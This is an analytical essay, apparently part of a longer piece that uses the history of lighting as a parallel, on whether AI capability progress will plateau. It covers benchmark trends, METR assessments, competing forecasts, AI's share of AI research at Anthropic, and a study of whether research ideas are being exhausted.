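In late 2026, broad measures of AI ability were rising faster than they had a few years earlier. The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of more than fifty benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score per model. Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. Globaia, a site that charts Epoch's data, lists scores of 122 for OpenAI's GPT-4 (March 2023), 150 for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 174 for Anthropic's Claude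 Fable 5.2 (November 2026). The rise was about 12 points a year up to GPT-5 and 19 points a year after it, so progress did not plateau with GPT-5, even though that model disappointed many people.

Epoch's points are a much weaker measure than lumens. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only the differences between scores are meaningful. Epoch also recalculates old scores when it adds new tests. Nobody has derived a maximum score, so one can't calculate the remaining room for improvement the way one can for a lamp that gives 137 lm/W out of a possible 414.

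A single benchmark does have a maximum, 100%, but it comes from the test. Suppose a model's chance of solving a problem is

chance = 1 / (1 + e^(−(ability − difficulty)))

and its ability rises by one unit a year, starting level with the difficulty. Its yearly scores are then 50%, 73%, 88%, 95% and 98%. The annual gain shrinks from 23 points to 3 although ability rises at a constant rate. This is the same logistic curve that fitted the filament record, but here the ceiling would be 100% however much room AI had left to improve.

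METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, measures models by how long the tasks they can complete take a skilled person. Understanding AI, a newsletter, calculates that GPT-2 could complete two-second tasks and GPT-5 three-hour ones, which are 5,400 times as long. According to Globaia, the best model by April 2026 succeeded half the time on tasks of about 17 hours, though METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present set of tasks. Human time has no built-in upper limit as a measure, and it is meaningful outside the test. But the result depends on which tasks and people METR chose, and the
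 method can't assign a human time to a task that nobody can do.

### A better filament or a new lamp?

The speed-up of 2024 did not need a new network design. Epoch AI links it to reinforcement learning and reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Developers have also given models tools, such as the ability to run programs. These changes keep the transformer, much as gas filling and the coiled coil kept the tungsten wire. Sood and Tellis's test for a new technology is whether it uses a new scientific principle, and by that test a reasoning model is an improvement to an existing technology.

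Written reasoning does more for a transformer than coiling the wire did for the bulb. Coiling brought bulbs a little closer to the 52 lm/W limit of bare tungsten but did not change that limit. Written reasoning raises the limit, because it lets a transformer solve problems that most theorists think it cannot solve in a single pass. The infrared mirror is a closer parallel, since it keeps the filament but raises its theoretical limit about fivefold. However, the mirror does not work well in practice, while written reasoning does.

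The lamp argument depends on what "the transformer" includes. A single pass through the network has a proven limit, but nobody has derived one for a transformer that writes notes, runs programs and checks the results, apart from the limits that apply to all computers. The next large gain could come from another change in how people use the network, so a plateau might end without a successor to the transformer.

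### Four views of what comes next

The inventor Ray Kurzweil expects plateaus but thinks they don't matter much. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) summarises his theory that each technology follows an S-curve and flattens, but successive technologies form "a cascade of S-curves", each steeper than the last, so overall progress stays exponential. The best evidence for this in AI is the switch from LSTMs to transformers, which made loss fall faster as compute increased.

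Lighting supports only part of Kurzweil's theory. New methods arrived, but not every one brought faster improvement than the last. The price of light fell more slowly when fluorescent lamps spread after 1950 than it had when electricity replaced gas. Efficacy also cannot keep growing exponentially, because the best LED products, at 230 lm/W, are less than one doubling from the limit of 414 lm/W. Fisher and Severini describe a forecast by the historian Henry Adams, who extrapolated from the growth of coal extraction and expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025.

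A second group expects the present approach to continue and perhaps accelerate. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that if the acceleration compounds, a "naive extrapolation" leads to superintelligence within a year. The evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR spent 11 weeks examining internal test scores, staff surveys, and data on computing and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation and saw no clear bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data for the next twelve months.

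The estimate is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the conclusion.

It is also unclear whether the acceleration will compound. According to Globaia, a single jump in pace fits the data as well as a loop in which each gain speeds up the next. If the pace stays at double, 2027 will bring two years' worth of progress at the earlier pace. If it compounds, the forecasters of the AI Futures Project estimate four to five years' worth, based on their model. All six expect an AI in 2027 that can match the best human researchers at an AI company.

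Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, thinks language models will have to give way to systems that learn how the physical world behaves. One of LeCun's arguments is that errors accumulate when a model writes one token at a time. If each token has an independent chance e of spoiling the answer, the chance that n tokens are all sound is

(1 − e)^n

If the chance of an error at each token, e, is 0.1%, the chance of an answer with no errors, (1 − e)^n, is 37% for 1,000 tokens and less than 0.01% for 10,000. The formula is correct, but it assumes that errors are never corrected, which is doubtful because a model can notice a mistake and fix it. Models that complete tasks lasting many hours must either correct their mistakes or make very few serious ones.

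Research without a clear score provides better evidence for LeCun's side. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the research questions of two unpublished conference papers to two agents running on Claude Opus 4.8, one paper per agent. Each agent had six days and $3,000 of model use. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors graded the resulting papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, mostly answered criticism by adding caveats, and left more than half of their model budget unspent.

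The study has only two cases, the reviewers knew an AI had written the papers, and stronger models have come out since. An OpenAI model that repeated one of the tasks failed in similar ways. But Kirgis and colleagues did not test a different kind of network, so the failures may come from how companies train language models rather than from the design LeCun wants to replace.

Sayash Kapoor, who co-led that study, does not expect a plateau. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, although they see a "growing chasm" between tasks with checkable answers and open-ended ones. They think the pace of AI's effects on society will depend more on human and organisational change than on capabilities. They give the example of medicine, where faster drug discovery still leaves years of clinical trials. In *A guide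 to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) warned that people who adopted this view because GPT-5 disappointed them might have misunderstood the view.

The evidence for slow adoption is good. *AI as Normal Technology*, the original essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that in safety-critical fields, the use of AI lags decades behind invention. Globaia cites a Stanford report that puts the use of AI agents below 10% in most business functions. The first electric lamps also took decades to come into wide use. But slow adoption isn't evidence about a method's technical limit, so this view is compatible with any of the other three. The delay may be shortest inside AI companies, which can use a new model in their own research as soon as it is trained.

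### How much AI research does AI do?

The history of lighting has no parallel for AI systems that help to build their successors. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* is the most detailed account of this work by a developer. Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from 1% in March. "Led" means Claude did most of a task from a general request and a person approved the result. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but none of it was fully automatic.

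IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic reached this figure. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into a hierarchy, with 378 kinds of task at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how people and AI did each kind, and a separate Claude model rated the AI's part on a six-level scale from Epoch AI. According to Globaia, these ratings were the same as those of staff 59% of the time and within one level 97% of the time. Two staff members gave the same rating only 35% of the time, so the ratings depend a lot on individual judgement. The figure also comes from a single company, which used its own model to rate its own model's work.

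Claude's share of the work is different from how much it speeds up research. If Claude did its 26% instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go 1 / (1 − 0.26), or about 1.35, times as fast. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the recent doubling in pace to AI, which corresponds to a factor of about 1.7. If both estimates are roughly right, much of the gain must come from tasks that people still lead with Claude's help, which agrees with METR's view that the speed-up comes mainly from AI assisting researchers. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that an AI able to design its own successor without people is "not inevitable".

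Finding a successor to the transformer would require choosing good experiments as well as coding quickly. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures one part of this skill with eight AI research problems. The model under test proposes experiments and interprets the results, while a fixed coding agent runs them on a single chip for up to 40 hours. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same rules, and the best attempt at each problem set the standard. A model that takes 20 hours to reach the score the expert reached in 40 has a multiplier of 2.

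Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, up from every 14 months before that. Final scores, however, have doubled every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Both trends can be true because an expert's progress slows towards the end of a run. If the last 20 hours add only a few percent to the expert's score, a slightly better model can reach that score in half the time.

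The test leaves out some of the hardest parts of research, such as choosing a problem worth solving. Every task also has a clear score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method in four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though four tasks are too few for the drop to be statistically significant.

Jaffe and Sherburn also had an AI model classify 540 submissions by originality. It found none with a component that was new to the literature, but the human experts' submissions contained no such component either. The result therefore doesn't show a weakness specific to AI researchers, and a 40-hour experiment on one chip may be a poor place to look for inventions. A review, *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), cites more worrying results, in which research agents explored a narrower range of questions than people do and teams of agents did worse than their best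 member.

The new matrix-multiplication algorithm shows that AI can find a new method when a proof can confirm that it works. A search for new network designs is partly similar, because anyone can measure a small network's loss. But the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale, so an AI that judged designs only by small experiments could easily underrate the one that would perform best at full scale.

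### Are new ideas running out?

The search for a successor could also fail because too many researchers work on the same method. Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, looked for signs of this in 7.18 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025. They treated each noun in a title or abstract as an idea. A noun counts as stable in a given year if at least ten papers use it that year and at least ten the next, and it counts as dead after three years without being stable. They then fitted a logistic curve, with an added starting level and an exponential decay after a chosen year, to the number of living ideas in each of three periods: the years before 2012, when the image-recognition network AlexNet appeared; 2012–2017; and the years since the transformer.

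Each breakthrough raised the ceiling, but the number of living ideas later fell below it, slightly after AlexNet and sharply after the transformer. The number has begun to turn down again since large language models arrived, though Lu and colleagues call the period after 2022 "too thin" for a firm conclusion. They found a similar cycle in structural biology. If they are right, Kurzweil's cascade could slow because each successful method uses up the variety that the next one would come from.

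The evidence that research has become more concentrated is fairly strong. AI's share of computer science papers rose from 40% in 2017 to over 55% in 2025, and 54% of the recorded moves between fields ended in AI. The Gini coefficient of keywords, which is 0 when all are equally common and approaches 1 when a few dominate, rose from 0.26 to 0.33 after decades with little change. The history of lighting gives some reason to worry about this, because the blue LED came from a few groups that worked on gallium nitride after the large laboratories had turned to other things.

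The evidence for exhaustion is much weaker. The formula has six adjustable numbers, and the cycle from 2012 to 2017 has only six yearly counts, so a close fit means very little. The most recent fall may come partly from the definition of a stable noun. Because the data end in 2025, no noun can pass the test for that year. Unless the team corrected for this, the 2025 count would gain no new ideas and lose some old ones, so the curve would bend down whatever researchers were doing.

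Nouns are also an uncertain measure of ideas. "Attention" and "transformer" were ordinary words before 2017, so a paper could introduce the most important network design of the decade without adding a new noun. Lu and colleagues got similar results with phrases, which partly answers this objection. A term can also disappear because researchers solved the problem it described.

Publication counts also miss whatever companies keep secret. Anthropic said it made redactions to METR's report to remove information that could help other developers, so some of the most useful recent ideas are probably not in any paper. And the best models improved faster during the same years for which Lu and colleagues found the steepest loss of ideas.
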